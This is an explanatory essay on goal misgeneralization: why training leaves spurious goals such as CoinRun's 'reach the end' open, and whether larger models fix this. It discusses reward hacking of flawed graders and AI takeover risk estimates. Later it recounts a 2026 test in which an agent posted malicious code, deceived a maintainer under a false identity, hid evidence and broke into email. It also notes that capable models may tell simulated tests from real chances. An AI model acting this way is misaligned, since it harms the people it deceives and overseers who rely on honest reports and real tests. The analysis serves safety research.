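If the coin is always at the end in training, as in standard CoinRun, the agent meets only two of the four kinds. Paths with both features earn a reward, and paths with neither don't. Four rules fit these observations:

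| Rule | Coin and end | Neither | Coin only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow paths with a coin (intended) | Follow | Ignore | Follow | Ignore |
| Follow paths to the end | Follow | Ignore | Ignore | Follow |
| Follow paths with both features | Follow | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Follow paths with either feature | Follow | Ignore | Follow | Follow |

A million more levels of this kind would not rule out any of the four rules. Adding one rewarded path that has a coin but doesn't lead to the end would leave only the intended rule and "either feature". Adding one unrewarded path that leads to the end without a coin would then rule out "either feature", leaving only the intended rule.

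With n yes-or-no features, inputs come in 2ⁿ kinds, and if training covers k of them, 2^(2ⁿ − k) rules fit the training data. Adding a third feature that always agrees with the other two, such as the brightness of the path, raises the number of rules that fit from 4 to 64. Each new kind of example halves that number. No developer could cover every kind of input in a real task, but networks often generalize correctly because training finds some rules much more readily than others.

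Extra parameters don't shorten the list. A classifier with two weights and a threshold can already represent all four rules in the table, and so can any larger network. In terms of probability,

P(coin rule | data) / P(end rule | data) = P(coin rule) / P(end rule),

because both rules fit the data equally well and the data cancel out. Training a network isn't exactly this kind of calculation, but the formula shows where any effect of size has to come in. It must change the ratio on the right.

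A small example shows how a bias can determine which goal a model learns when the training data fit both. Let the coin feature be +1 when present and −1 when absent, and let the end feature be +3 or −3, because the wall at the end is more conspicuous than a coin. The two features always agree in training, so logistic regression that starts from zero weights adds some multiple of (1, 3) at every step, and the weight on the end stays three times the weight on the coin. With weights of 1 and 3, a path that has a coin but doesn't lead to the end gets 1 × 1 = 1 from the coin and 3 × (−3) = −9 from the end. The classifier rejects the path, although no training example favored the end over the coin.

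The maze agents that pursued a dish instead of cheese did so more readily when the dish took up more of their input, which is consistent with networks favoring features that are easier to detect. A larger network that detected coins as easily as walls might therefore be less biased toward walls. But it might also pick up another conspicuous feature that a small network misses.

For agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the general case. A level θ does not distinguish the two goals if every policy that is best for the spurious goal is also best for the intended one:

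best policies for the spurious goal on θ ⊆ best policies for the intended goal on θ.

The condition requires any policy that is best for the spurious goal to also be best for the intended goal, but not the reverse. A policy can be best for the intended goal and do badly on the spurious one. Training on a level that meets the condition never penalizes an agent for pursuing the spurious goal as well as possible.

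### Identical training, different shortcuts

Real training procedures also leave such choices open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same ID accuracy. They looked for this by training a model repeatedly, changing little except the random seed.

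They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
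| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies still differed much more under shift than on ImageNet. They varied less than the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images and more on altered contrast and ObjectNet. All the BiT copies started from the same pretrained network, so repeating the pretraining might have made them vary more. However, two BiT copies disagreed on only 25 percent of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 51 percent for ResNet-50. A scaled-up model can be more consistent overall even if its training doesn't determine how it handles a given shift.

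These image tests don't set one cue against another, but an experiment on language models comes closer to doing so. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a text model with 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accuracy. The team then tested the models on sentences where other clues gave the answer, and measured how closely each model's guesses about men and women in various jobs followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy.

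Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to rely on the gender shortcut to a similar degree, so chance differences in pretraining had lasting effects. The experiment used only one model size, small by current standards, so it doesn't show whether larger models vary less. It does show that models could reach high accuracy whether or not they relied heavily on the shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to expect extra parameters to help by themselves. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings can fit the examples perfectly. Two random draws of a simplified wide network had the same in-distribution error, but a small shift aimed at one tripled its error and hardly affected the other.

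Underspecification is different from cases where the shortcut really does improve in-distribution accuracy. For instance, a classifier used ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. Since a doctor may have known things that the picture doesn't show, the most accurate model on such pictures has to use the ink. A better learner would then use the shortcut more consistently. The same can happen to an agent if a mistaken grader rewards the wrong behavior more than the right one.

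### Do results on images carry over to goals?

An agent's goal connects its actions over many steps, so an agent with the wrong goal can repeatedly err in the same direction. A classifier's error on one image has no effect on the next, and OOD accuracy is not a goal the classifier pursues. Larger CLIP models did better on animals against unusual backgrounds, but mostly because they recognized animals better. Better recognition would help an agent reach the wall (the spurious goal) as much as the coin (the intended one). Tests of how much a model relies on a cue are more relevant to whether a larger model would drop a spurious goal, and in those tests size had no consistent benefit.

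Agents also affect the data they see, whereas a classifier gets the same training pictures whatever it answers. An agent's experience can therefore lack diversity even when the training levels are diverse. For example, a game might place some coins in a side room, the only place where "get the coin" and "reach the end" call for different actions. An untrained agent might wander into the room in 20 percent of its episodes, while one that has learned to run to the end does so in 0.1 percent. Over 10,000 episodes, the first agent would have 2,000 chances to learn the difference and the second would have 10. A larger network that learns to run to the end sooner could end up with fewer corrections, unless the developer makes the agent keep exploring.

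Third, reward training is usually narrower than pretraining. A web collection covers a large part of what people write about and photograph. Reward training covers tasks that developers can set up and score, and a long episode may produce only one reward. The evidence that broad data made CLIP robust therefore applies mostly to pretraining. Reward training looks more like fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. In the theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, such fine-tuning determines a classifier's behavior on the kinds of input the dataset covers and leaves the rest to pretraining.

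If the intended and spurious goals never conflict during reward training, pretraining may determine which one the model learns, and a model trained on a lot of text about what people want may start out closer to the intended goal.

### The best case for larger models

Larger models may well have better goals, and so be safer, even if the extra parameters aren't the cause, because developers usually train them on more data and more kinds of task. This is a reasonable forecast for commercial models, though it depends on what the added data contain. In CoinRun, training on a thousand times more levels didn't correct the agents' goal, but a small change in where the coin could appear did.

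Ajeya Cotra doubted in 2022 that variety would be enough either. The *Appendices* to her essay on AI takeover, published on Cold Takes, describe developers who train increasingly powerful agents on diverse tasks, using human feedback and automatic rewards. She expected this to lead to a takeover eventually, even if the developers tested for unintended behavior and trained it away. She thought a takeover could be avoided, but expected that this would require a change of strategy.

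More recent work gives some support to targeted training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so a correction found on a small model can be useful on a larger one. But the larger models improved because they received the corrective training, and every fault already had a public benchmark, which a spurious goal that nobody has noticed would not have.

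A better argument for size itself is that larger models may learn more from rare counterexamples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can end with a spurious goal when the share of levels that distinguish it from the intended goal is smaller than the gap between the reward training reaches and the best possible reward. If a larger network gets closer to the best reward, rarer counterexamples will be enough to rule out the spurious goal. But with no counterexamples at all, the spurious goal already earns the best possible reward, so getting closer to that reward doesn't rule it out.

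A large network can also fit the counterexamples in its training data without learning the intended rule. In the experiments on hair color, wide networks fitted every blond man in the training set and then failed on new ones. An agent could similarly learn to get the coin in levels that look like the corrected ones and run to the end in all others, earning full reward in training with its spurious goal nearly intact. Varied counterexamples make this harder than many copies of one counterexample would, so the benefit of size probably depends on the data here too.

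The third argument is that a capable language model can understand a stated intention. If a developer writes "collect the coin", the model doesn't have to infer the goal from rewards. This is an advantage over the CoinRun agents, which had no instructions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention 2023 work by Starace that tried to use task descriptions to bias an agent toward the intended goal.

But instructions leave a similar choice open. Here, "the user asked for this" takes the place of the coin, and "the grader gives credit for this" takes the place of the end of the level. If the two always agree in training, the same four rules fit the training data. A model that understands the request perfectly can follow any of them, because it also needs to understand the request to predict what the grader will reward.

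When the user's request and the grader's judgment disagree, training favors the grader's judgment because it determines the reward. Suppose that on 50 of 1,000 tasks the grader gives credit only to an answer that looks right but isn't. A model that does what the user asked earns credit on 950 tasks, while one that aims for credit can earn it on all 1,000. A small model may be unable to find the grader's mistakes, and then both aims earn it about the same credit. A larger model can find them, so training will push it toward exploiting them, and only better grading will correct this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the spurious one, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

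In a 2026 incident, a model seemed to know that people would object to what it was doing. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how an agent running Anthropic's Claude, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, posted malicious code on GitHub and used a false identity to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The agent also hid evidence of what it had done and broke into the maintainer's email. In alignment researcher Paul Christiano's retelling, it considered whether it could "tell some lies to the human". An agent has little reason to hide its actions unless it expects people to object, so this one probably didn't act as it did because it failed to understand their wishes. The incident doesn't reveal what goal the model had learned, or whether a smaller model would have behaved better.

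### What researchers expected in 2025 and 2026

The same worry about grading came up at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced Christiano. Christiano is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. According to Field, both regard this method as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Hinton said more generally that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things".

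Christiano also said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be powerless to stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. That estimate also depends on how fast AI improves and how governments respond, so it doesn't measure how often training produces wrong goals.

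In an interview the same month, Christiano was more specific about remedies. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task) to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He relies on these remedies, not on model size, to change what training rewards.

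Others were more positive about existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected, though he still put existential risk from AI at at least 5 percent. In the same article, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says the field is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. If Leike and Hubinger are right, the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about larger ones, because people can still check most of what today's models do.

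A commenter replying to Hubinger's *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* on the Alignment Forum is more optimistic. The commenter argues that pretraining gives models a benign starting point, and that reinforcement learning selects only weakly for harmful goals, probably too weakly to overcome that starting point. The commenter also cites existing systems as evidence that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization.

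This argument addresses the right quantity, the odds between goals before reward training begins. Suppose those odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the intended goal, and each task with a grading mistake shifts them by 1 percent toward the wrong one. After about 700 such tasks, the odds are even. If each mistake shifts them by only 0.1 percent, it takes about 6,900 tasks. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones or whether the shifts multiply in this way. But the commenter's conclusion depends on how much reward training developers do and how often the grading is wrong. The argument gives no particular reason to expect more parameters to help, except perhaps by improving what the model learns in pretraining.

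Events at OpenAI suggest that a good starting point isn't always enough. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, the company scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. This is only one model, and the cause could be its training rather than its size. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, doesn't appear to expect scale to solve the problem. His *An Alien Mind* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary with the same title, lists among his main points that OpenAI will hold back further scaling as needed.

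Even if the remedy is to train on situations that distinguish the intended goal from a spurious one, developers may be unable to use the most important ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, proposes first making sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and then extending this to "dangerous inputs", where it could succeed in acting against people. A developer can move a coin and watch an agent miss it without any harm, but it would not be acceptable to give a powerful system a real opportunity to take control to see whether it would. Developers therefore have to rely on simulated opportunities, and a more capable model may be better at telling those from real ones.
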